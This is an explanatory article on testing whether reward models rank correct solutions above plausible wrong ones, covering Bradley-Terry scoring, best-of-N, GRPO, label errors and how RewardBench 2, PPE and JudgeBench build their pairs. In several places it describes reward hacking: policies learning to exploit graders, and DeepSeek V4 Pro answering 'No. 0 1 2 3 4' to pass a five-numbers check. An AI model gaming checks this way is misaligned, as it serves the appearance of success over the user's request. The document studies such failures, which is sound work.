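# Testing whether reward models rank correct solutions above plausible wrong ones

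## What reward models do and why plausible wrong answers matter

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a number meant to track how good the answer is. Most reward models are themselves language models with a small change at the output end. Developers use the number to pick one answer from several, or to train another language model. During this training, the language model (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Lambert (2025) calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

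When a question has a right answer, as in mathematics or programming, one can check a reward model directly by scoring a correct solution and a wrong one and seeing which scores higher. The test is easy when the wrong answer is off topic, but hard when it is a solution that reads well and has an error in one line, or a program that fails only on an unusual input. These plausible wrong answers matter most in practice because of how selection and training use the scores.

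### Kinds of grader

Here, "grader" means any system that scores or compares answers. Graders differ in what they return and in what people have to label to build them.

A scalar reward model gives a whole answer a single score. Developers build one by adding a small layer to an existing language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score, and then training it on comparisons between answers to the same question. An outcome reward model instead returns the probability that a solution is correct, and it learns from solutions individually labeled right or wrong. In the version Lambert describes, training copies the final answer's label onto every token (word fragment) of the solution, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is labeled correct throughout.

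Process reward models score each step of a solution. Steps are usually labeled correct, neutral or incorrect, and these labels are harder to obtain than a single label for the whole solution. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists three sources of step labels: human annotators, other language models, and Monte Carlo rollouts. In the rollout method, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. Ranking whole solutions then requires combining the step scores. Taking the mean lets good steps make up for a bad one, while taking the minimum gives the solution the score of its worst step.

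A judge is a language model prompted or trained to compare or score answers in words. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one version that answers only yes or no to whether the final answer is correct, another that gives a verdict on every step, and a third that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Judges have become common in the training of large models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with a judge that follows a written rubric, and that it uses the policy itself as the judge. The paper also reports that Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks candidates in a tournament of two-way comparisons.

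The last kind is the verifier, which returns pass or fail, usually by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or by running tests on a program. (Some of the literature also calls learned graders "verifiers".) *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) treats the verifier as the definition of correctness and the reward model as a proxy for it. It relates the two through a function h(r), the probability that an answer with score r passes the verifier. If h increases over the whole range of scores, the higher-scoring of two answers is always more likely to pass, but if h falls near the top of the range, the highest-scoring answer is less likely to pass than one scored slightly lower.

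For mathematics with known answers, many developers use a verifier instead of a reward model. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that DeepSeek-R1's developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning because of their cost and because policies learn to exploit them. But a verifier needs a reference answer or a set of tests, which aren't available for proofs, partial credit or most open-ended questions.

### The Bradley-Terry model

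Most scalar reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), gives

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training looks for scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the loss

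L = −log P(better beats worse) = log(1 + exp(r(worse) − r(better))).

Originally, the "better" answer in a pair was the one a person preferred. It can also be a correct solution paired with an incorrect one. Lambert points out that a model trained on such pairs is still a Bradley-Terry model, because the loss is the same.

When both answers get the same score, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the correct solution leads by one point, P rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31; if it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. At a lead of four points, the loss is only 0.02, so the pair has little further effect on training. If most training pairs contain obvious errors, a reward model can therefore reach a very low loss while its scores hardly separate a correct solution from a subtly wrong one.

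The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Suppose a reward model gives the correct solution 4 and the wrong one 3 on one question, and gives them −6 and −7 on another. Both pairs yield P = 0.73 and the same loss. Adding 100 to every score on the second question would not change the loss. Training on comparisons within a question therefore leaves the general level of each question's scores undetermined, which is why Agnihotri and Kapoor describe Bradley-Terry scores as meaningful only within one prompt. A wrong answer could score 4 on a question where the correct one scores 5, and a correct answer could score 4 on a question where the wrong one scores 2. Both rankings are right, but a rule that accepts every answer scoring at least 4 would accept a wrong one.

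Reward models are restricted to comparing answers to the same question because of how people collect the data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory does not require this restriction, and proposes comparing answers across questions too. This would make scores for different questions at least partly comparable. With an ordinary reward model, scores have to be fitted to labelled data after training if they are to mean the same thing for every question.

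### Choosing answers and training on scores

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a grader. It draws N answers to a question from the policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, drew 16 answers per question from an eight-billion-parameter model, ranked them with each of 113 reward models, and treated the top answer as if it were the model's only response. Since the procedure takes a maximum, it depends only on the order of the scores.

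Reinforcement learning repeats the scoring thousands of times and changes the policy in between. One widely used algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). At each step, the policy generates a group of answers to a question and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score to get that answer's advantage. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Many set-ups add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting state.

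Agnihotri and Kapoor, who tested a grader built by their own company, used 32 questions per step with eight answers each. If a verifier scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and two of the eight are correct, the mean score is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question, if the eight answers are all correct or all wrong. In their runs, this was true of 57% of the groups.

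Subtracting the mean also removes any constant that a Bradley-Terry reward model adds to all scores on a question, which is part of why the two methods work together. But a reward model, unlike a verifier, hardly ever gives eight answers identical scores, so even when all eight are wrong, it scores one highest and the update makes that answer more probable. Agnihotri and Kapoor deliberately create such differences with a reward that gives a failed solution partial credit for the share of its steps before the first error. Whether the extra signal helps depends on whether the ranking of the wrong answers reflects differences in their quality.

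### Why plausible wrong answers are the test that counts

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, includes an example small enough to follow by hand. The question is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. It illustrates superposition, in which one system is in several states at once, rather than entanglement, which links the states of separate particles. Liu and colleagues scored three answers with URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a public reward model. The last two columns of the table show how GRPO would adjust the scores if these three answers formed a group, first by subtracting the mean and then by dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The original form of GRPO includes this division, but Agnihotri and Kapoor leave it out.

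| Answer | Score | Minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("superposition") | 4.48 | −0.06 | −0.65 |
| Wrong, one word changed ("entanglement") | 4.47 | −0.07 | −0.76 |
| Wrong, same error in a longer sentence | 4.66 | +0.12 | +1.41 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has a 0.5025 probability of being preferred to the one-word error, which is barely better than chance. The longer wrong answer is preferred to the correct one with probability 0.54. Best-of-N therefore discards the correct answer here, and GRPO makes it less probable while reinforcing the longer wrong answer. The small gaps don't protect the policy, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences. Liu and colleagues chose this single example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

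Such cases matter even when they are rare, because selecting answers by score favors the errors that a grader overrates. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works this out for best-of-N. If all of a policy's possible answers to a question are ranked by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the rank u of the answer that best-of-N returns has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. At N = 64, roughly half of all selections come from the top 1% of scores. If that top 1% consists of errors that the grader overrates, best-of-64 can return a wrong answer about half the time even when the grader orders the other 99% perfectly.

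Best-of-N can return only answers that the policy already writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the policy and on the number of draws. If one answer in a hundred contains an error that the grader scores above everything else, a set of 16 answers includes such an error 15% of the time, and a set of 256 does so 92% of the time. In reinforcement learning, however, each update raises the probability of the answers that scored well, so an error that began in one answer in a hundred can become the policy's normal way of answering.

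Drawing more samples can also make up for a grader that rejects correct answers, but not for one that accepts wrong ones. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct, and a strict grader rejects half of those but never accepts a wrong one. Then 16 draws have a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer that the grader accepts, and that chance approaches 100% with more draws. If a lenient grader instead accepts every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones, 68% of the answers it accepts are correct, and more draws do not raise that percentage. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves the general result for graders that return only accept or reject. The wrong answers that a grader accepts are, almost by definition, the ones that are plausible by its criteria.

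With real reward models, this does harm less often than the argument might suggest. Gui and colleagues took public sets of 32 answers per question and ran 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all came from a set of short programming problems, and some of the drops were large. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, keeping the best-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 17 percentage points compared with picking a program at random. The failures may be concentrated in code because a reward model that reads a program without running it has little chance of detecting the unusual input on which a hidden test fails, so wrong programs can look very much like right ones. They used only 32 answers per question and did not train a policy against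 these reward models, so their results do not rule out failures that appear only under heavier optimisation.

The wrong answers used to test a reward model should resemble the ones it has to grade in practice. In best-of-N and GRPO, all the candidates come from one policy and answer one question, so they tend to share vocabulary, layout and most of their reasoning. Many early tests of reward models instead took the good answer from a strong language model and the bad one from a weak model. Liu and colleagues object that a reward model can pass such a test by recognising the stronger model's style, and they generated both answers with the same model for most of their set.

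## Deciding which solutions are correct

A labelled pair needs one solution known to be correct and one known to be wrong. The source of these labels has to be more reliable than the grader under test, because each wrong label penalises a grader for ranking the pair correctly. Developers use reference answers, unit tests, functions that check a constraint, majority votes among models, agreement between judges, and expert review. These methods check different things, so a solution can pass one and fail another.

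### Where labels come from

Reference answers are easy to use once someone has solved the problem. A program extracts the final answer from a solution, puts it in a standard form and compares it with the reference. A match shows only that the final answer is the expected one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the errors that automatic checkers make. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based comparison accepts are correct, but it accepts only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, it accepts 35% to 58% of correct answers. The correct solutions that it rejects can end up labelled as wrong in a test set's pairs.

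The reference may also be wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that an outside audit corrected 161 of 498 items (32.3%) in a test set for turning questions into database queries.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A program that passes may still fail on other inputs, so the usual error is accepting wrong programs, the opposite of the usual error with reference answers. HumanEval is a standard set of short programming problems, and Gupta and Joshi report that expanding its tests 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. Most of the effort goes into writing good tests. Language models can reduce that effort, but in one audit 61.9% of the tests they wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

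A constraint-checking function tests a property of the text, such as whether it avoids the letter u. It takes almost no compute and is usually accurate, but it doesn't test whether the text answers the question.

Where no reference exists, developers can sample many solutions from several models and treat the most common final answer as correct. This requires only computation, but agreement is good evidence only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time, their majority answer is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time when they always err together. Language models' errors tend to overlap, and one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading language-model judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

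The same problem arises when developers keep an item only if two judges give the same verdict. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of items. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of items, and only 1.2% of the labels kept are wrong. If they share half their mistakes, they agree on 90% of items, and 5.6% of the labels kept are wrong. More judges help if they are different enough. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used judges to look for label errors in HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Models trained on the data disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the errors that the judges confirmed, and on 87% to 95% of those that judges from three model families confirmed unanimously.

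Of the sources here, only experts can certify a whole solution, including a proof, because they can read the reasoning as well as the final answer. They are also the most expensive. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set of scientific and logical reasoning, annotators had to pass a competency test and complete training. Three of them then marked the first wrong step in each solution, and could skip any item outside their knowledge. The process still discarded about 15% of the items. Careful human labelling also produces errors. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgements on the steps of maths solutions.

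### How RewardBench 2 was built

Malik and colleagues used most of these sources in RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 questions in six domains. About 70% of the questions are previously unreleased messages that people sent to chatbots, which the WildChat project collected with their consent. The researchers started with around 3,000 questions and reduced them to 1,865 through further checking and filtering. Outside the Ties domain, each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

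The last column of the table shows the share of audited items whose labels look suspect. These figures come from a later audit, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026).

| Domain | Questions | Source of the answers | Check on the labels | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary answers, plus answers written under an instruction to make subtle errors | Agreement between two judges, with spot checks by hand | 10% |
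| Precise instruction following | 160 | One model's answers to a question with an added constraint | Checking functions, then every item by hand | 21% |
| Maths | 183 | Solutions from a pool of eight models | Majority vote, then every item by hand | 9% |
| Safety | 450 | Models ranging from cautious to deliberately permissive | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then by hand | 7% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to the question, plus answers to altered versions of it | The method by hand, but not every item | 10% |
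| Ties | 102 | Researchers, with help from models | By hand | Not audited |

In the factuality domain, GPT-4o first sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate. The researchers assembled these into sets of four, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each set, and dropped the sets where the two models' judgments differed. This removed around 30% of the data. The discarded sets probably included many of the harder ones, so the filtering that made the labels cleaner may also have made the test easier.

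For maths, each model wrote five solutions per question, and the most common final answer became the reference. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model, then judged whether each solution matched it. Exact matching was unreliable because real users ask questions whose answers need rounding, include units or take a sentence to state. The small model was also unreliable, so the researchers checked every maths item by hand.

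The focus domain labels answers by how they were produced. A language model rewrites the question slightly, and answers to the rewritten question serve as wrong answers to the original. This works as long as the two questions call for different answers. The first RewardBench includes pairs built in a similar way, and Land and Bikel found one where the method failed. A user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The answer labelled correct is vague filler, while the one labelled wrong, apparently written for a question about warping, gives specific advice that solves the user's problem.

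Malik and colleagues say they checked every safety example by hand, though Land and Bikel say in their summary that roughly half were checked. Malik and colleagues also left out categories of request where reasonable people disagree about what a model should do. The Ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a grader ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

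### What to decide before labelling

Some solutions are correct under one sensible definition and wrong under another. The evaluator should choose the definition before seeing the grader's scores, because seeing them first makes it tempting to resolve each doubtful case in the grader's favour.

**Valid reasoning.** In one question from JudgeBench, a test set for judges, the solver must count the pieces that result from two cuts through a square and a triangle that touch each other. Land and Bikel found that both solutions in the pair reach the right answer, six, through muddled reasoning, but one is labeled correct and the other wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether a checker is wrong to accept such a solution depends on what its designer meant to reward. If only the final answer counts, both solutions are correct and the evaluator should drop the pair. If the reasoning counts, someone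 has to read it, because comparing final answers doesn't show whether the reasoning is valid.

**Format.** The evaluator has to decide whether format is part of correctness and which roundings, units and equivalent forms to accept. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In another JudgeBench pair, the question asks for the letter of the right option written five times. Both solutions find the right value, 14, which is option E. The one that ends with 14 in a box is labelled correct, and the one that ends with eight Es is labelled wrong. The evaluator also has to decide which mathematical conventions apply. For example, the geometric mean of 8 and −10 is undefined in the real numbers, but it is 4i√5 if complex numbers are allowed.

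Unit tests can accept a wrong program. One problem in the first RewardBench asks for the average of the integers from n to m, rounded to the nearest integer. The program labelled correct computes (m + n) / 2 in Rust, which drops the fraction, so for 1 and 2 it gives 1 instead of 2. The program labelled wrong adds 1 before dividing and gives the right answer here, but the unit tests missed the difference. Adding tests reduces such errors but doesn't settle every case. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, Gupta and Joshi report that extended tests rejected 15.3% of the samples that the original tests had accepted, but on inspection only about half of these were wrong. The evaluator also has to set the time limit and choose the available libraries, since a good program can fail because the test environment lacks a library it uses.

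A response can satisfy a checkable constraint and still be poor. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request and added that the response must contain exactly five numbers. The model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Three judges gave this response an average of 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

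To limit this problem, Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a question from the same model, so that their overall quality would be similar. They also removed constraints that spoil almost any answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the chosen answer worse. Even so, this domain has the highest share of suspect labels in RewardBench 2, mostly because one answer meets a constraint literally while another serves the constraint's purpose better.

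Some items can't be labeled correct or incorrect under any rule. *OSReward* (2026), a test set of recorded attempts at computer tasks, dropped 109 attempts, about 10% of its annotated pool, instead of forcing a label on them. Evaluators should report how many items they dropped and why, since dropping doubtful cases tends to make a test easier.

### How label errors change the score

Let a be a grader's true pairwise accuracy and e the share of pairs with a reversed label. The grader agrees with the label when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e). It also agrees when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e, because there are only two possible rankings. The observed accuracy is therefore

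observed = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader scores 95% and a grader with a true accuracy of 95% scores 90.5%. A label error rate of e multiplies the gap between any two graders by 1 − 2e, so here a 5-point gap shrinks to 4.5 points. An evaluator who knows e can recover the true accuracy as (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

The effect on the list of apparent mistakes is much larger. The 95% grader disagrees with the label on 9.5% of pairs, and on half of those (4.75% of all pairs) the grader is right and the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found something similar in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to misclassify, where 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors fell on images flagged as mislabelled. Selecting pairs because graders fail on them can likewise raise e, so the hardest test sets need the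 most careful labels. Anyone studying a strong grader's failures should check the labels first.

The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the grader's mistakes. Without that assumption, an observed score of 90.5% with 5% label errors could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. The lower end becomes realistic when the labels and the grader's training data come from the same model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) criticises the first RewardBench because GPT-4 supplied some of its labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

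### Audits of published test sets

Land and Bikel audited the labels of both RewardBench versions, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected answers from 114 models and looked for items on which the stronger models disagree with the label more often than the weaker ones. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and fits a curve to each item:

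P(model agrees with label) = c + (d − c) · σ(k(θ − b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1; b is the item's difficulty; and k is the steepness of the curve. The rate of agreement with the label is c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If d = 0 fits better, agreement falls as ability rises, and the item is suspect.

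This check flagged 874 of 19,164 items, a total that excludes ties and items on which every generative model gave the same answer. GPT-5.4 read arguments from models on both sides and judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. That is about 710 flagged items and about 550 of the 18,290 unflagged ones, so rechecking only the flagged items would leave a large share of the doubtful labels in place.

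The rates vary a lot with the source of the label. In RM-Bench, the method flagged 1% to 3% of maths items, which are labelled by matching final answers, and 10% to 12% of code items, which are labelled by unit tests. The highest rate, 32%, is in the hard version of RM-Bench's chat questions. These pair a very short correct answer with a long, well-formatted one that contains an error, to test whether graders prefer style to substance. The short answer is often too short to be useful. For a question about how to make escargot, the answer labelled correct is a one-sentence summary, while the one labelled wrong is a full recipe.

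The audit flagged 9% of the hand-checked maths items in RewardBench 2 as possibly mislabelled, a higher rate than for the automatically labelled ones in RM-Bench. This is probably because RewardBench 2 uses open-ended questions from real users, while RM-Bench uses competition problems with definite answers. Some of the flags are also false alarms, raised when a wrong solution closely resembles the right one or includes a fuller explanation. But hand-checking missed some real errors. In one item, the task is to solve an equation containing both c and C, and the solution labelled correct confuses the two. None of the generative models' judgements in the audit matched that label.

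Test sets also inherit errors from one another. A JudgeBench item asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels before it hits the ground. The original answer is 209.1 metres, but when the problem was converted to multiple choice for another test set, the answer key became 198.7. JudgeBench copied that key, so one solution in its pair is labelled "correct" although both are wrong.

These figures are estimates, because a language model judged most of the items and strong models can share a misconception. Six of 165 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with expert-checked answers, were flagged even though Land and Bikel treat its answer key as correct. The audit also covers only 1,385 of RewardBench 2's 1,865 questions. A flag is best treated as a reason for a person to check the item. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) takes this approach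 for database queries, with a program writing a report on each item and SQL experts deciding whether the label is right.

### Contamination

The questions used to test a reward model can overlap with those later used to test the policy it trains. If both are tested on the same well-known maths exam, for example, their results may agree partly because they share questions. Malik and colleagues compared their questions with twenty widely used evaluations, using a decontamination toolkit from an earlier project, and ensured that none overlapped. Screens that look for shared wording can still miss paraphrases and translations.

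Test pairs can end up in a grader's training data, especially once a test set is public. Mislabelled items offer an indirect way to detect this, because a grader that has learned the test set will tend to reproduce its wrong labels, while one that judges solutions accurately should usually contradict them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on RewardBench 2, matched 78% of suspect labels, against 38% for comparable models. They don't treat this as proof, because a reward model may have picked up the same labelling habits from other data, and they could not search its unpublished training data. Evaluators who build their own test can avoid much of the problem by writing new questions and keeping the final set private.

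### Splitting the data

An evaluator needs three separate datasets. The development set is for choosing between reward models or between versions of a judge's instructions. The calibration set is for estimating how likely a solution is to be correct given its score, and for setting a threshold. The final test set is for measuring the finished grader, ideally once.

Choosing a judge's instructions and measuring its accuracy on the same pairs inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 versions of the instructions on 400 pairs, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% by luck. On new pairs, that version will score about 80%.

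The evaluator should split the data by question, so that all solutions to a question are in the same set. RM-Bench, for example, includes each correct and each wrong answer in three styles, which gives nine pairs per question. If the evaluator assigns these pairs to sets at random, most questions will appear in more than one set, and a grader tuned on some of a question's pairs will already have been exposed to the facts that decide the others. A single label error can also affect all nine pairs. For the same reason, rewordings of a question should be in the same set, as should versions of a programming problem in different languages.

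The final set needs the most careful labeling, because its errors directly affect the reported accuracy. Land and Bikel note that doubtful pairs may still be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples. Label noise does more harm in calibration. If 5% of the calibration labels are wrong at random, answers that are certain to be correct will appear correct only 95% of the time, and the fitted probabilities will be too low at the top of the scale.

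## Choosing wrong solutions that are hard to reject

Once the labels are reliable, the difficulty of a test depends mostly on its wrong solutions. A pair of correct and wrong solutions is most informative when the error is the only difference between them. If the wrong solution is also shorter, clumsier or by a different writer, a reward model can rank the pair correctly without checking any reasoning.

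### A worked example

Squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x, where √ means the non-negative root, can add solutions that the original equation doesn't have. A solver therefore has to substitute each candidate back into the original equation.

| Solution | Text | What a grader has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Squaring gives x² = x + 6, so (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0 and x is 3 or −2. Since √9 = 3 but √4 is not −2, the answer is x = 3. | |
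| Obvious error | Squaring gives 2x = x + 6, so the answer is x = 6. | The square of x is x², not 2x |
| Plausible error | Squaring gives x² = x + 6, so (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0 and x is 3 or −2. Since both are real numbers, the answers are x = 3 and x = −2. | −2 does not satisfy the original equation |

A grader can rank the pair with the obvious error correctly just by preferring longer answers, so a correct ranking is little evidence that it can spot a false line of algebra. A few such pairs are still worth including, because a grader that fails them probably has a basic fault, such as a score with its sign reversed.

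The plausible error tests whether the grader accounts for the false roots that squaring can add, or checks −2 by substituting it. The two solutions share their first sentence and are about the same length, and everything in the wrong one is true until its last clause.

### Three sources of wrong solutions

The easiest way to build pairs is to take the correct solution from a strong model and the wrong one from a weak model. Besides the problem of recognisable style, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives two other objections to mixing models. A weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, and judges tend to favour answers from the model they are built on, which distorts the result whenever that model wrote one of the two solutions.

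Another way is to insert an error into a good answer, or to ask a model for a subtly wrong one, as RewardBench 2 did for some factuality questions. This gives the evaluator close control, since the location and type of error are known. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) argues that forced errors look different from the ones models make unprompted, so they don't represent what a reward model encounters in training.

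Inserting an error can also make a solution contradict itself. Suppose an editor changes (x + 2) to (x − 2) in the correct solution above and leaves the rest alone. The next clause still gives −2 as a root, so a grader can catch the contradiction without knowing about false roots. When a model makes the same slip while writing, its later lines usually follow from the slip. Reward models seem sensitive to such contradictions. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers in maths questions with random ones, so that the solutions no longer matched the questions. This generally changed a reward model's scores more than deleting the question did.

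The remaining way is to sample many answers to one question from a single model, check them all, and pair a correct one with a wrong one. Both answers then come from the same model, and the errors arise as they do in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. This is the best source for most purposes, but it needs a reliable automatic check and can't produce errors that the model never makes. Inserted errors are still useful for testing a specific suspected weakness.

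Natural errors also leave some ways for a reward model to pick the correct solution without judging its reasoning. Even among one model's answers, correct solutions may differ from wrong ones in length or layout. If a checker rejects correct solutions because of their format, it produces pairs that differ only in format. A solution can also reach the right answer by luck, with worthless reasoning.

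Luck produces a right answer more often when fewer answers are possible. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check both the reasoning and the final answers of solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It was extremely rare for one to be right and the other wrong, because invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right answer when the answer could be almost anything. The paper also tested models on choosing the better of two responses, where a guess succeeds half the time. Three models reached the right verdict with a flawed critique 26% to 44% of the time. Guesses on multiple-choice questions succeed at a rate between these two cases, so pairs of solutions to those questions need more checking than pairs from open-answer maths.

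### How PPE builds its pairs

Frick and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test set with two parts. One part contains human votes between chatbot answers. The other part, on correctness, uses natural errors and was built in six steps.

1. Choose 500 questions at random from each of five benchmarks, or take every question if a benchmark has fewer. The five are MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions at college level), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check).
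2. Draw 32 answers to each question from one model. Repeat this for four models, with a new random choice of questions each time. The models are Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.
3. Mark every answer right or wrong with the benchmark's own checker.
4. Drop each question on which under 10% or over 90% of the model's answers are correct. With 32 answers, this keeps questions with 4 to 28 correct ones.
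5. Keep 128 of the remaining questions for each model and benchmark, or fewer if too few remain. The result is 2,555 questions with 81,760 answers.
6. Draw five pairs from each question, each with one correct and one wrong answer. This gives about 12,800 pairs.

The researchers chose 32 answers because a larger sample is more varied and more likely to include an answer that exploits the reward model. Step 6 is needed because a judge can't easily compare 32 answers at once, while a scalar reward model can score them all.

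The filter in step 4 has to remove questions with no correct or no wrong answers, since they yield no pairs. Frick and colleagues widened it to remove questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. They wanted to exclude questions that are too easy and those where a model sometimes guesses the right option with nonsensical reasoning. The wider filter only partly excludes guesses. A model that guesses at random among ten options, the maximum in MMLU-Pro, still has a 40% chance of getting at least 4 of 32 right, which is enough to keep the question. With the four options in GPQA, the chance of staying within the limits is 97%. Some pairs may therefore consist of two guesses, which could partly explain why no grader in the comparison ranked more than 63% of the GPQA pairs correctly.

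The filter also removes questions that matter in training. It almost always removes a question that a policy answers correctly 99% of the time, even if the grader scores the rare wrong answer above the correct ones and best-of-N would pick it. It also removes questions that the policy almost never gets right, where finding the one good solution among 32 would help most. PPE also doesn't test how a grader ranks 32 wrong answers, which matters in reinforcement learning. An evaluator can keep the rejected questions as a separate test.

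The limits also apply to each model separately. A question that GPT-4o-mini always answers correctly may still pass the filter for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a grader's scores on the two models' answers come from different sets of questions. A difference between the scores could reflect the questions or the style of the answers.

### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

Tan and colleagues reasoned that if a model can't answer a question consistently, it will also have trouble telling its own right answers from its wrong ones. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, checked them, and kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

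Some answers failed the automatic check only because of their format. In pairs built from these, a judge could use format instead of correctness to pick the right answer, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini extract each answer and check it regardless of format. They dropped every answer on which the two checks disagreed, and inspection by hand confirmed that format had caused the disagreements. They also randomly downsampled some categories to balance their sizes. They later repeated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers.

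| Category | Source of the questions | GPT-4o pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 51 |
| Maths | LiveBench | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 31 |
| Total | | 350 | 270 |

To test the starting idea, the researchers had four models solve the questions directly. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64%. The two rates differ more within categories, so the difficulty of solving a question is only a rough guide to the difficulty of judging its pair. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems but judged only 60% of the coding pairs correctly, while in maths it solved 59% and judged 75%.

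Because one model writes every answer, the pairs are unusually hard for that model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so the Claude pairs also seem harder in general. (A score below 50% here need not be worse than guessing, since a judge sees each pair in both orders and inconsistent verdicts count as wrong.)

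A rough calculation separates the two effects. If a judge loses h points on its own answers and the Claude set is d points harder for everyone, GPT-4o's scores give d − h = 2.7 and Claude's give d + h = 19.5, so h is about 8 points and d about 11. This assumes that both judges lose the same amount on their own answers and that the effects are additive. The sets also differ in their mix of categories, so the figures are approximate.

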